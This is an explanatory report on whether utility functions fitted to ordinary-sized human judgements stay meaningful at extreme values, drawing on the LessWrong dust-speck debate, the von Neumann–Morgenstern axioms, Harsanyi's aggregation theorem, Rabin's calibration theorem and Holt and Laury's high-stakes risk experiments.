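# Whether utility functions fitted to human judgement can be trusted at extreme values

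## What the question is and where it arose

A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better or preferred outcomes. Economists use such functions to describe what people choose, and some moral philosophers use them to work out what people ought to choose. In both cases the numbers are usually based on human judgements about cases of a familiar size, such as a few lives, an ordinary sum of money or a known illness. The resulting formula also gives numbers for much larger cases, such as ten trillion people, or populations too large to fit in the observable universe. Philosophers, decision theorists and economists disagree about whether the numbers for such extreme cases still mean anything. One unusually plain statement of the disagreement comes from an exchange between readers of a blog post about specks of dust.

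### Fitting a function to judgements about lives

Suppose a rescue service wants a rule for choosing between plans. It asks its director how many people saved for certain would be as good as a 50% chance of saving 10 people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. She answers 5. When the service changes the 10 to 20, she answers 11, and when it changes the 10 to 100, she answers 48.

Comparing a sure thing with a gamble requires their expected utilities. An option's expected utility is the sum of each possible outcome's probability times its utility. The simplest rule sets the utility of saving *n* people at *n*. An even chance of saving 100 then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50, so a director who followed the rule exactly would have answered 50, whereas this one answered 48. On the two smaller gambles the rule gives 5 and 10, and she answered 5 and 11. Most people fitting a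 function would attribute these small differences to imprecision and keep the straight line. Fitting a function means choosing a family of formulas and then finding the member whose predictions come nearest to the judgements.

A function's calibrated range is the set of cases in which it has been compared with actual judgements, which here runs up to 100 lives. An extreme case is one whose numbers lie far outside that range. Nobody asked the director about saving 37 people, but the fitted rule gives a utility for it, and few would worry about that. The rule uses the same arithmetic to give a utility for saving 10^50 people.

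The size of the unit has no significance, because multiplying every utility by 7 and adding 3 would not change the director's choices. Only the ratios between differences are meaningful. On the fitted rule, for example, saving 100 people instead of none matters twice as much as saving 50 instead of none. A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern justifies treating choices this way. *VNM expected utility theory*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, explains that anyone whose behaviour satisfies four reasonable-seeming axioms is in effect maximising the expected value of some function. The theorem does not specify the function's shape, and it applies to someone who has preferences over every possible gamble, including gambles on absurdly large outcomes, whereas the director has given only three answers.

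Her rule also contains a moral assumption that expected utility does not require. Setting the utility of *n* lives equal to *n* is additive aggregation, which means valuing an outcome by summing the harms and benefits to each person, so that each additional person counts the same. A director who gave each further life slightly less weight than the one before could maximise expected utility just as consistently. One participant in the LessWrong thread on *The Intuitions Behind Utilitarianism* objected that economists do not add utilities across people at all, so anyone who does is making a claim of moral philosophy and needs to argue for it.

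Moral philosophers do something close to fitting even when they write down no formula. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes ethicists as trying to "curve fit" their intuitions, with different ethicists making different trade-offs between the simplicity of a principle and its accuracy about cases. He notes that anyone can achieve perfect accuracy by giving up on the curve and going with their gut each time. Such a person, however, has no principle to consult when they have no intuition about a case or their intuitions conflict. *Arguments for Utilitarianism*, a chapter of an online introduction to the subject, concedes that no neutral rule settles which should give way when a well-supported principle conflicts with a strong judgement about a particular case. Systematic people tend to keep the principle.

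### The dust-speck case

The standard example of such a collision is the dust-speck case, which the American rationality writer Eliezer Yudkowsky published in *Torture vs. Dust Specks* on 30 October 2007. The choice is between torturing one person for 50 years and putting a speck of dust in the eye of each of 3^^^3 people.

The arrows are a notation of the computer scientist Donald Knuth for numbers too large to write with exponents. One arrow is ordinary exponentiation:

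3^3 = 3 × 3 × 3 = 27

Two arrows mean repeated exponentiation, worked from the top of the tower downwards:

3^^3 = 3^(3^3) = 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987

Three arrows repeat the two-arrow operation in the same way:

3^^^3 = 3^^(3^^3)

That last expression is a tower of 3s about 7.6 trillion levels high. A tower of only three levels already equals 7.6 trillion, and one of four levels has about 3.6 trillion digits. Ordinary multiplication has no visible effect on a number as large as the full tower. When a reader asked what 3^^^3 times a trillion to the trillionth power is, Yudkowsky answered that it is 3^^^3, "or as close as makes no difference". The multiplication adds about 12 trillion digits, a negligible fraction of the digits already there.

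A fourth arrow, which appears below, repeats the step: 3^^^^3 = 3^^^(3^^^3). One builds this number by making a tower, using its value as the height of the next tower, and continuing through 3^^^3 towers. *Graham's number*, an encyclopedia article, points out that the number of towers alone far exceeds the roughly 10^185 Planck volumes (among the smallest volumes with any physical meaning) in the observable universe. Graham's number itself, once an upper bound in a mathematical proof, is far larger than 3^^^^3. It is the 64th term of a sequence that begins with 3^^^^3, in which each term gives the number of arrows in the next.

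Yudkowsky answered that the torture is the lesser evil. He insisted that the specks have no distant consequences, such as car crashes, which leaves only the moments of irritation to weigh against the 50 years of torture. The case depends on this condition. If one speck in a quadrillion caused a fatal accident, 3^^^3 specks would kill more people than any physical universe could hold, and almost everybody would choose the torture without having to take a view on additive aggregation.

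A participant whom others in the thread call Mitchell demanded that the defenders of addition say how many specks would equal the torture. Another offered a rough rate, at which an average second of the torture is about as bad as 10,000 specks spread over 10,000 people. Fifty years contain nearly 1.6 billion seconds, so at that rate the torture equals about 16 trillion specks. (The commenter mistakenly put the total at less than 2 trillion.) This is far smaller than 3^^^3, and the commenter was right that the argument never needed so large a number. But 16 trillion is still about two thousand times the present population of the Earth. Even on this modest estimate, the specks become worse than the torture only when they affect far more people than anyone has ever had to make a decision about.

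Philosophers have discussed similar cases in academic journals. Theron Pummer's *Intuitions about large number cases* compares at least two years of torture for one person with mild hangnail pains, each lasting a minute, spread over a large number of people. Bloggers still discuss the original case. In March 2026, *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture*, by Bentham's Bulldog, again took the utilitarian side, this time with infinitely many specks.

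### The exchange under the 2008 post

Yudkowsky returned to the subject three months after posing the puzzle. Paul Gowder, a critic, had objected that Yudkowsky's verdict on the specks rested on intuition as much as the opposite verdict did, and that Yudkowsky had never argued for the intuitions he relied on. Yudkowsky's reply, *The "Intuitions" Behind "Utilitarianism"*, accepts the first objection. He writes that we have only intuitions to argue from, and that moral thinking consists of correcting some intuitions in light of others.

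Yudkowsky starts from the intuition that saving more lives is better than saving fewer. Suppose $100 could fund either five $20 efforts that save 5,000 people each or one effort that saves 50,000, twice as many in total. Someone who feels that 5,000 lives and 50,000 lives deserve the same effort will sometimes pick the five small efforts and save fewer people than they wanted to. This feeling is an example of scope insensitivity, the tendency of stated valuations to change little when the number affected changes greatly. Yudkowsky adds that the value of saving a life here should not depend on how many people exist on the far side of the universe, so saving three lives is worth three times as much as saving one, however many others there are. Both arguments start from numbers of the size that relief agencies deal with, but the rule he draws from them has no upper limit.

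In one exchange among the hundreds of comments that followed, two readers stated the problem directly. LessWrong's rerun of the post dates the original to 28 January 2008, but the comment that opened the exchange almost certainly dates from January 2011. Its writer mentions being in New Orleans after the Joint Mathematics Meetings, which were held there in 2007 and 2011, according to the American Mathematical Society's *About the JMM*. The writer was presumably a mathematician or a student of mathematics. The reply came from another reader, not Yudkowsky, since it refers to "Eliezer's point" in the third person.

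The New Orleans commenter proposed two responses to the dust-speck case. One was to set the disutility of a speck at 1 divided by Graham's number, so that even 3^^^3 specks would add up to practically nothing. The other was to decline the question. The commenter argued that a utility function is a tool "intended to be used in This World", and that nobody has to make it behave sensibly for 3^^^^3 participants because that many are physically impossible. This number has one more arrow than Yudkowsky's, but the argument is unaffected because 3^^^3 people are also impossible.

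The respondent objected to the tiny disutility by pointing out that if a single air molecule striking the eye had a disutility of 1 over Graham's number, then enough air pressure to kill a person would also have negligible disutility, because no real quantity of air contains anywhere near Graham's number of molecules. The example is imperfect because the molecules all strike one person and together do something that none of them does alone, while each speck lands on a different person. Yudkowsky says elsewhere in the thread that harms to the same person need not add up linearly. But the proposal fails even without this example. If a speck had a disutility of 1 over Graham's number, and torture had anything like an ordinary magnitude, nobody would have reason to spend a penny to keep dust out of the eyes of the whole human race, yet people buy goggles to protect their own. Yudkowsky similarly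 observes that someone who felt so large a gap between torture and trifles would never stop to consider an extra pinch of salt in their soup. So this way of handling the extreme case gives wrong answers about small cases, which anybody can check.

Declining the question has no such drawback, and the respondent met it with a different argument. If a utility function stops corresponding to utility at extreme values, the respondent said, it is only an approximation of utility. The respondent granted that one may not need a model that works at the extremes, but added that "when a model does hold for extreme values, that's generally a good sign" of its accuracy.

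Another commenter responded to both points. The commenter readily agreed that the function is an approximation, since it is the work of an ape's brain modelling itself, and a few significant figures are enough for an ape that does not expect to affect more than a few billion people. The commenter also argued that the good sign can point the other way, because a model that implies somebody should be tortured to spare people a blink has failed at the extreme, which by the respondent's own standard is a bad sign for the model. The retort was that 3^^^3 people blinking is nothing like one person blinking, and that the commenter did not comprehend the size of the number. The one-line reply was that this was self-evidently silly.

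### Three meanings of "meaningful"

The participants were partly arguing about different things, because someone who demands that a utility function remain meaningful at extreme values may have any of at least three worries.

The question may be whether any judgement fixes the function's value at the extreme. The rescue director's answers are good evidence for its values at 10, 20 and 100 lives. At 3^^^3 lives, the fitted function has the value 3^^^3 only because whoever fitted it preferred a straight line. One of the thread's participants challenged the defenders of addition on this point, asking, "On what basis are you choosing that functional form?" A direct judgement about the extreme case would provide the missing evidence. Many readers immediately judged in favour of the specks, with great confidence, and someone could add that verdict to the data and fit a function that respects it.

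Even if a judgement fixes a value, that value may be incorrect. Pummer calls an intuition reliable if it gives those who have it a reason to believe what seems true to them, and a vivid intuition about hangnails or dust may not be reliable in this sense. The standard of correctness depends on the function's purpose. For an economist, the value is correct if it matches what the person would choose, supposing there is a fact about what anyone would choose with 3^^^3 lives at stake. For a philosopher who believes in moral truths, those truths are the standard. Philosophers who do not believe in them usually appeal to what a person would endorse after enough reflection, but it is an open question whether reflection would lead everyone to the same view, or to any definite view.

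Another, practical question is whether anyone needs the value to make a decision. The New Orleans commenter's refusal answers only this question. No one will ever have to choose whether 3^^^3 people get dust in their eyes, so an error in the function at that point will never cause a bad decision in that situation.

Most combinations of answers are possible. If additive aggregation is morally true, the director's straight line is correct at 3^^^3, although none of her judgements support it there. If it is false, readers who trusted their first reaction to the specks may have the right value but no use for it. A choice can also depend heavily on a value that nothing determines. For example, when an option in an ordinary choice has a very small probability of affecting a very large number of people, the expected-utility sum includes the utility of that large number. Unless utility is bounded,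 meaning that it never passes some fixed limit however large the numbers grow, that one term can outweigh all the others.

The New Orleans commenter and the respondent could therefore both be right. The commenter holds that nobody needs the function at extreme values. The respondent agrees, but holds that its behaviour there is evidence about how well it works in the cases people do face. Whether that inference is sound depends first on how much the ordinary cases constrain the curve, and a great many curves fit three answers about a hundred lives or fewer.

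## How functions that agree on ordinary choices differ at large numbers

Three formulas for the value of saving *N* lives all closely match the rescue director's answers but give very different values when *N* is large. The example is original to this report, and the value of *K*, one million, is arbitrary.

Linear: N

Logarithmic: K ln(1 + N/K)

Capped: K(1 − e^(−N/K))

Here ln is the natural logarithm and e is about 2.718. The linear formula adds one unit for every life. The logarithmic formula adds a little less for each further life than for the one before, but the total still grows without limit. The capped formula's additions shrink so fast that the total never passes one million, which makes it a bounded utility function.

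| Lives saved | Linear | Logarithmic | Capped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 99.995 | 99.995 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 999.5 | 999.5 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 95,310 | 95,163 |
| 1 million | 1 million | 693,147 | 632,121 |
| 10 billion | 10 billion | 9.2 million | 1 million |

Up to 1,000 lives, the formulas agree within 0.05%. When *N* is much smaller than *K*, the logarithmic and capped formulas both give roughly *N* − *N*²/(2*K*), which at 1,000 lives is only half a life less than the linear value. At ten billion lives, the linear value is more than a thousand times the logarithmic one and ten thousand times the capped one.

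The director's answers could not have distinguished between the formulas. For an even chance of saving 100 people, the linear formula predicts an answer of 50, the other two predict 49.999, and she answered 48. A gamble on 1,000 lives would hardly help, since the predictions would then be 500 and 499.875. At larger numbers, the formulas lead to different choices. Given a choice between saving ten million people for certain and an even chance of saving ten billion, someone using the linear or logarithmic formula would gamble, while someone using the capped formula would take the ten million.

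In the dust-speck case, the logarithmic formula gives the same verdict as addition. If *n* specks have a badness of K ln(1 + n/K), and the torture is as bad as 16 trillion specks at full weight (the rough rate from the LessWrong thread), the specks overtake the torture at a number with about seven million digits. The number 3^^^3 is far larger, and taking its logarithm does little more than remove one level from a power tower of 7.6 trillion levels. Under the capped formula, no number of specks is worse than a million specks at full weight, so the torture is always worse. Larry D'Anna, a commenter on *The “Intuitions” Behind “Utilitarianism”*, took this position when he told Yudkowsky that he was "dealing with an asymptote". His position requires the specks' total badness to have a ceiling below the badness of the torture, not just that later specks count for less.

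The value of *K* is as uncertain as the choice of formula. With *K* at 625, the capped formula predicts 4.98, 9.92 and 48.0 for the gambles on which the director answered 5, 11 and 48, which is closer overall than the straight line's 5, 10 and 50. But it also implies that she would rather save 1,000 people for certain than take a 79% chance of saving ten billion. Hardly anyone would believe this of her, and it is more likely that the curve is overfitted, matching a small error in one answer. A theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin concerns similar extrapolations from utility functions for money. In *The notion of a geocentric universe has come under criticism from Copernican astronomy*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2014) complains that a function with a marked bend between 0 and 100 "can't possibly make any real-world sense".

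### What the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem guarantees

This uncertainty remains despite the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which shows that a consistent person's preferences fix a utility function almost completely, but only for the gambles that the preferences cover. The proof in the HET Website's *The von Neumann-Morgenstern* starts from a set of outcomes and the simple lotteries on it, which are gambles over finitely many of those outcomes. The person's preferences over all these gambles must satisfy four conditions.

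The LessWrong essay *Against utility functions* defines completeness as the requirement that, for any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Independence requires that someone who prefers A to B still does when both are mixed with the same chance of a third outcome. The remaining condition, continuity, deals with extreme outcomes. It requires that if the person prefers A to B and B to C, there is some probability *p*, strictly between 0 and 1, for which a gamble that gives A with probability *p* and otherwise C is exactly as good as B.

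Anyone whose preferences meet all four conditions has a utility function whose expected value ranks gambles in the same order as those preferences. Only the function's scale and zero point can be chosen freely.

This result depends on gambles, because all three formulas rank certain outcomes identically. Under each of them it is better to save more people, even with ten billion lives at stake. Neel Krishnaswami, the LessWrong participant who had asked defenders of addition how they chose their functional form, inferred that a phrase like "exactly twice as bad" has no clear meaning. If *U* ranks outcomes correctly, then so does 2^U, and an outcome that is twice as bad as another on one scale need not be twice as bad on the other.

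Yudkowsky answered that the two functions rank gambles differently. When he calls two punches to two faces twice as bad as one, he means something that a person's choices can reveal. If one punch is as bad as a one-in-a-billion chance of somebody being tortured for a week, then two punches are as bad as a two-in-a-billion chance. This answers Krishnaswami's objection about meaning, but it gives no reason to think that people have such preferences, and Yudkowsky did not claim that the one-in-a-billion rate was a good one.

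Suppose the director could judge every gamble on up to 1,000 lives consistently and with unlimited precision. Her preferences would determine her utility function over that range, precisely enough to distinguish the formulas, which differ by half a life at 1,000. They would not determine its values above 1,000, even at 1,001. For example, a function that equals *N* up to 1,000 and adds half a unit for each life after that matches the linear formula exactly on every gamble she has judged.

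She might extend her preferences to larger numbers by thinking harder, but rationality probably doesn't require her to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, many hold that rationality makes demands only on the judgements a person actually has. Most decision theorists also require preferences to be "coherently extendible", which means that one could fill the gaps in them without breaking the other conditions. Her ordinary preferences meet this requirement, but it doesn't determine how to extend them, because any of the three formulas would fill the gaps coherently.

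She may also have no preference to discover. Gelman (2007) denies that preferences exist, in general, before someone asks people for them. One of Yudkowsky's commenters thought it was meaningless to say he had any preferences about 3^^^3 specks, which he distinguished from having inconsistent or badly formed ones.

### What continuity assumes about extreme outcomes

Continuity rules out any outcome so good or so bad that no reduction in its probability could make up for it. It therefore requires that some chance of fifty years of torture, perhaps an inconceivably small one, be worth accepting to avoid a speck of dust in the eye on an otherwise ordinary afternoon. Yudkowsky accepts a similar general principle, that a small enough chance of a far worse harm is preferable to a certain lesser harm.

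Yudkowsky's defence is that people already live this way. They sneeze without calling a doctor, even if they insist that no sum of money is worth the slightest chance of losing a life. He also borrows an example from the computer scientist Peter Norvig. In Isaac Asimov's stories, a robot's first law, against harming humans, has strict priority over its other two. Norvig pointed out that the lower laws would never influence such a robot's behaviour, because some tiny effect on human safety would always decide what it did.

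These examples make strict priority seem impossible to live by, at least for anyone who thinks through its consequences. They are weaker evidence that people have the precise exchange rates that continuity requires. A commenter on *Why you must maximize expected utility*, another LessWrong essay, reasoned backwards from the usual examples of continuity and concluded that people do not have consistent preferences about rare bad events. Someone who doesn't see a doctor after a sneeze may have made a considered trade-off, or may never have thought about the risk.

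Continuity also does not favour any of the three formulas when gambles have finitely many outcomes, because it guarantees that a balancing probability exists but does not specify its size. This changes when a gamble has infinitely many outcomes, such as a 1/2 chance of saving 2 people, a 1/4 chance of saving 4, a 1/8 chance of saving 8, and so on for ever. Under the linear formula, each possibility contributes 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite. Any chance of playing this gamble, however small, would then be better than saving any fixed number of people for certain, which violates continuity. The logarithmic formula has the same problem when the numbers grow faster, and only a bounded function avoids it altogether.

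Krishnaswami cited a related argument from Vann McGee's *An Airtight Dutch Book*. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the person offered it, that together guarantee a loss. McGee argues that unbounded utilities make a person vulnerable to one. This is a reason to cap utility that doesn't depend on anyone's feelings about large numbers of victims. However, it is only as strong as the requirement that a utility function handle infinite gambles, which no one can offer, and it doesn't determine how high the cap should be.

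### Measuring the far end

Gambles can measure utility as well as define it. In the method known as the standard gamble, an interviewer would ask the director to compare saving 1,000 people for certain with a chance *p* of saving ten billion, where the alternative is that nobody is saved. The interviewer adjusts *p* until she finds the options equally good. With the utility of saving nobody set at 0, her answer gives:

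u(1,000) = p × u(10 billion)

u(10 billion) = u(1,000) / p

Someone using the linear formula would answer 1 in 10 million. The logarithmic formula gives about 1 in 9,200, and the capped formula about 1 in 1,000. These answers are so far apart that even a rough estimate would show which formula was closest.

The director may be unable to give even a rough answer. She has to judge a number of people larger than the population of the Earth and, in the same comparison, a chance that may be as small as 1 in 10 million. Because the utility of ten billion lives is calculated by dividing by *p*, mistaking 1 in 10 million for 1 in a million changes the result by a factor of ten. Her experience of saving dozens of people would not alert her to the mistake.

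The interviewer could avoid the tiny probabilities in the direct question by asking in stages. She first asks what chance of saving 10,000 is as good as saving 1,000 for certain, then what chance of saving 100,000 is as good as saving 10,000 for certain, and so on up to ten billion. Multiplying the seven answers gives *p*, the chance of saving ten billion that is as good as saving 1,000 for certain. Someone using the linear formula would answer 10% at every stage. The last stage, from one billion to ten billion, separates the formulas especially well, because the logarithmic answer is 75% and the capped answer is practically 100%.

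Errors multiply across the stages, but not disastrously. If each of her answers were a fifth too high, the product would be about 3.6 times too high, far less than the factor of a thousand that separates the linear and logarithmic answers. The stages still require her to judge vast numbers, and more often than the direct question does. If a billion and ten billion both seem to her like a great many people, she will want to be nearly certain of saving the ten billion before she gives up the one billion. Her answer will then look like strong evidence for a cap, regardless of what she would think if she could grasp the difference.

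### Choosing a curve without measurements

Without usable judgements about extreme values, the choice between curves has to rest on something else, such as simplicity. The linear formula has no constant to set, while the other two need a value for *K*, and it is hard to see why a million would be a better choice than a billion. Yudkowsky appeals to simplicity when he writes that "complication is to be avoided" in multiplying by quantities and probabilities, though he allows that the value of a single event, such as a piece of music, may be as complicated as you like.

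Physicists have good grounds for trusting simple formulas, because many have made correct predictions far outside the range they were fitted to. Formulas for the value of lives have no such record, because nobody has checked one at ten billion lives. Not knowing where a curve bends is also a poor reason to conclude that it never does. *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful*, an essay on LessWrong, points out that one person's preferences can be modelled in infinitely many ways, and proposes asking which model is most useful and which has the fewest assumptions that mislead intuition. All three formulas would be equally useful to a rescue service that never saves more than 1,000 people at once.

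A better reason for the straight line is that each person matters equally, because this is a moral reason and would still apply if the linear formula were complicated. One participant answered D'Anna's talk of an asymptote by asking why it should be worse to put a speck in the eye of person 1 than in the eye of person 6,873, when both feel the same irritation. Another participant observed that if each death mattered less the more deaths had already occurred, a death now would hardly matter, since almost everyone who has ever lived has died.

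Under the capped formula, if *N* counts everybody ever rescued and ten million people have been rescued already, the next 1,000 lives together add less than a twentieth of what the first life added. The value of every rescue plan shrinks by the same factor, so the director would still make the same choices between plans, but she would have reason to spend about 22,000 times less money on any of them. She could avoid this by restarting the count with each decision. But then ten thousand separate rescues of a million people each would be worth 6.3 billion units, while a single rescue of the same ten billion people would be worth one million. It is hard to believe that the value of saving people depends on how the rescues are divided up.

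In *Only Aggregationists Respect the Separateness of Persons*, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argues that if each person's well-being is a separate good, we should ideally have a separate desire for each person's well-being. Five people being tortured to death is then five times as bad as one. His title reverses John Rawls's objection that utilitarians treat a society as though it were one large person, for whom gains in one place can make up for losses in another. The online introduction to utilitarianism quotes this objection in its chapter on the *Separateness of persons*.

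*Other-centered ethics and Harsanyi's aggregation theorem* discusses a more formal argument, due to the economist John Harsanyi. His theorem concerns a fixed group of people whose individual preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. If the group's ranking of options also satisfies those conditions, and follows the members' rankings whenever they all agree, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. If the weights are equal and each rescued person gains the same amount of utility, the value of saving *N* people increases linearly with *N*.

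Curved formulas conflict with the requirement to follow the members' preferences. Suppose ten billion people are in danger, and the choice is between a coin toss that would save all of them or none and a sure rescue of one million people chosen by lot. The coin toss gives each person an even chance of surviving and the lot gives each person 1 chance in 10,000, so everyone concerned about their own survival would want the coin toss. The capped formula ranks the sure rescue higher, with a value of 632,121 against 500,000 for the coin toss. The logarithmic formula also ranks the sure rescue higher if it saves 100 million people, when each person's chance is still only 1%.

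Krishnaswami complained that the defenders of addition were begging the question, since anyone can write down a utility function that yields the conclusion they like. His own example was a disutility of ST + S, where *T* is the number of people tortured and *S* the number of specks. He meant it to rank specks as less bad than torture without an asymptote, but it gives torture without specks a disutility of zero. Setting the disutility of the torture at 1 and that of *S* specks at S/(S + 1) does rank any number of specks as less bad than the torture, but this function has an asymptote. Krishnaswami's complaint also applies to equal importance, which can mean two things. It may mean that who suffers makes no difference. All three formulas respect this, since they depend only on the number of people. Or it may mean that each further person adds the same amount, however many others there are.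 This second meaning does yield the straight line, but only because it restates additive aggregation.

Intuitions about person 6,873 cannot settle the matter either. With *K* at one million, saving that person adds 99.3% as much as saving the first under either curved formula, and no one's intuitions can detect a 0.7% difference. People who find the example compelling presumably think that any difference at all would need a justification. The remark about past deaths and the problem of dividing up rescues give that view independent support. They make additive aggregation a reasonable moral premise, but the director's answers about 100 lives or fewer cannot confirm it. Mitchell, who had pressed the defenders of addition for an exact ratio between specks and torture, warned against accepting a system merely because it decides every case, if that means giving up judgements one was already clear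 about.

Johan Gustafsson argues that any utilitarian evaluation can be justified without aggregating different people's well-being, so rejecting sums need not mean rejecting utilitarian verdicts. Someone who believes that every life adds the same value may also have a curved utility function. *VNM expected utility theory* describes the theorem's utility as a decision utility, which characterises how a person chooses. A director might think saving 2,000 people is exactly twice as good as saving 1,000, yet prefer saving 1,000 for certain to an even chance of saving 2,000 because she dislikes gambling with other people's lives. A utility function fitted to her choices would be curved even though she values every life equally. Equal value implies a straight line only if her caution is a mistake. Harsanyi's argument treats it as one by requiring the group's ranking to follow its members' whenever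 they all prefer the better odds.

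## What economists found when they extended fitted utility functions

Utility functions for money are easier to check at large values than utility functions for lives. Economists can fit one to bets of about $100 and then work out what it implies about bets of $1,000, which people sometimes face. Matthew Rabin (2000), in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, did this and found that a common kind of fit fails badly.

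Rabin's best-known example is a coin toss on which a person loses $100 or wins $110. Many people turn it down, although it pays $5 on average. Economists traditionally explained this caution by diminishing marginal utility. An extra dollar adds less utility the richer a person already is, so winning $110 may add less than losing $100 takes away.

### Rabin's calibration theorem

Let U(w) be the utility of having total wealth *w*, and suppose that a person refuses the coin toss at every wealth level. Each refusal means that

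U(w + 110) − U(w) ≤ U(w) − U(w − 100)

The only other assumption is that marginal utility, the value of one more dollar, never rises with wealth. The 110th dollar won is then worth the least of the dollars won, and the 100th dollar lost is worth the most of the dollars lost. It follows that the 110th dollar won is worth at most 10/11 as much as the 100th dollar lost. These two dollars lie $210 apart, so marginal utility falls by at least 1/11 every $210. After 100 such steps, when the person is only $21,000 richer, an extra dollar is worth less than a ten-thousandth of what it was worth at the start.

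So steep a fall limits the total utility that any prize can add. To find the limit, let *D* be the utility of the person's last $100, which is what the coin toss puts at risk. The refusal means that the first $110 won adds at most *D*. Someone $110 richer would refuse the toss again, so the next $110 adds at most as much as the $100 just below it. That $100 is the less valuable end of the first $110, so it is worth at most (10/11)*D*. Continuing in this way gives

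D + (10/11)D + (10/11)²D + … = 11D

No prize can add more than 11*D* of utility. By the same reasoning, losing the first $110 removes at least 1.1*D*, losing the next $110 removes at least 1.1²*D*, and so on. Nine such losses total $990 and remove at least 14.9*D*. The person must therefore refuse a coin toss that would either lose them $1,000 or win them any sum, even a trillion dollars.

The theorem still applies if a person would accept the $100 toss once they were very rich. Rabin also considered someone who refuses the toss only when their wealth is below $300,000. With $290,000, that person must still refuse an even chance of losing $2,000 or winning $12 million.

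Almost nobody with such savings would refuse that bet, so the function makes false predictions about large stakes. Rabin concluded that it also wrongly explains caution about small ones. A utility function of wealth can produce caution only through diminishing marginal utility, and a $210 change in wealth barely affects what a dollar is worth to someone with ordinary savings. If utility is the logarithm of wealth, for example, a person refuses the $100 toss only when they own less than $1,100 in total. A function curved sharply enough to predict the refusal at ordinary savings does so for the wrong reason, as its false prediction about the bet on millions shows.

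This is a strong example of using a model's extrapolated predictions as evidence against it, partly because the extrapolation is short. People have experience of losing $1,000 and a fairly clear idea of what they would do with $12 million, so they can see that the prediction is wrong without having to trust their intuitions about numbers like 3^^^3.

### Disputes about the theorem

Rabin's derivation is sound, so the replies concern its premises. Gelman (2005) admired the paper but identified its key assumption as "translation invariance", meaning that the person refuses the same small bet across a wide range of wealth. A person's refusal at a single wealth level implies very little about large bets.

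Palacios-Huerta and Serrano (2006) argued in *Rejecting small gambles under expected utility* that the assumption is unrealistic. They used the coefficient of relative risk aversion, which measures how fast marginal utility falls as wealth grows. If the coefficient is 2, a 1% increase in wealth lowers marginal utility by about 2%. Someone with $300,000 would need a coefficient of about 270 to refuse the $100 toss, whereas empirical estimates are usually below 10. Palacios-Huerta and Serrano concluded that the paradox arises only for coefficients that real people do not have.

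However, people do refuse such bets at very different levels of wealth. Collins, in *Anomalies in expected utility theory*, describes an experiment in which Nicholas Barberis and colleagues offered clients of a bank's private wealth division a coin toss to win $550 or lose $500. The clients' median wealth was above $10 million, and 71% of them refused. Explaining a refusal at that level of wealth would require a coefficient of about 1,800. The experiment didn't follow anyone from poverty to wealth, so it doesn't show that any one person refuses at every level. But the result makes it hard to believe that ordinary estimates of the coefficient describe how people treat small bets.

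Cox and Sadiraj (2006) argued that expected utility theory doesn't require utility to be a function of total wealth. If it is a function of income, meaning the amount won or lost, refusing the bet implies only that u(110) + u(−100) is at most 2u(0). Refusing it at other wealth levels adds no new condition, so the chain of shrinking gains does not follow. A drawback is that a person who owns $11,000 and one who has just gone from $10,000 to $11,000 may rank the same future bets differently.

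Cox and Sadiraj also argued that if the theorem refutes expected utility, it threatens rival theories too. Suppose a person prefers $1,000 for certain to an even chance of $900 or $1,110, prefers $2,000 to an even chance of $1,900 or $2,110, and so on. Because all these amounts are gains, the chain of shrinking gains applies to any theory with a curved value for money gained, even if the theory includes loss aversion. In *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories*, Safra and Segal (2008) proved that arguments similar to Rabin's apply to a general class of theories that reject expected utility.

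Rabin's own explanation was loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains of the same size. It is a form of reference dependence, in which people value changes from some starting point rather than the total they end up with. Bleichrodt, Doctor and colleagues (2020), in *Resolving Rabin's paradox*, designed an experiment to find which assumption was at fault. They found that people's choices violated expected utility because of reference dependence, and that neither the curvature of the utility function nor the way people weigh probabilities contributed. If they are right, anyone who fits a utility function for wealth to these refusals is mistaking people's dislike of losses for a fact about the value of money.

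People may also ignore risks that they already face. Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2023), in *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, point out that most people's wealth is already uncertain because of their jobs, houses and investments. If this background risk is large enough, adding a small favourable bet can leave a person at least as likely as before to end up with any given sum or more. Anyone who prefers more money and considers all their risks together should then accept the bet. Mu and colleagues prove that, at plausible levels of background risk, no theory that assumes both conditions can account for people refusing such bets. This includes prospect theory, the best-known theory of loss aversion. The result suggests that people judge small bets in isolation, which makes those choices poor evidence of how they value their wealth as a whole.

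### Raising the stakes in the laboratory

Rabin worked out what refusing small bets implies about larger ones, while Charles Holt and Susan Laury raised the stakes in an experiment and paid the winnings. In *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (2002), they gave 212 people a menu of ten choices between a safer lottery, which paid $2.00 or $1.60, and a riskier one, which paid $3.85 or $0.10. Both lotteries had a 10% chance of the higher prize in the first choice, and this rose by ten percentage points with each choice, so the last was between $2.00 and $3.85 for certain. Someone interested only in the average payoff would choose the safer lottery four times and then switch. Choosing it more often indicates risk aversion.

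Holt and Laury then multiplied every prize by 20, 50 or 90. At the highest level, the safer lottery paid $180 or $144 and the riskier one $346.50 or $9. Many subjects made these choices twice, once for imaginary money and once for cash. The average number of safe choices among those who did both was as follows.

| Prizes multiplied by | Subjects | First round, small cash prizes | Large imaginary prizes | Large cash prizes |
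|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 93 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 5.8 |
| 50 | 19 | 5.3 | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| 90 | 18 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 7.2 |

In Holt and Laury's experiment, raising the stakes made people much more cautious when the money was real but made almost no difference when it was imaginary. At the highest real stakes, six of the 18 subjects chose the safer lottery whenever the riskier one had any chance of paying only $9. Holt and Laury concluded that people asked about large hypothetical stakes do not know how they would behave if the money were real. Judgements about astronomically large stakes are always hypothetical, so this result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to collect them by asking people.

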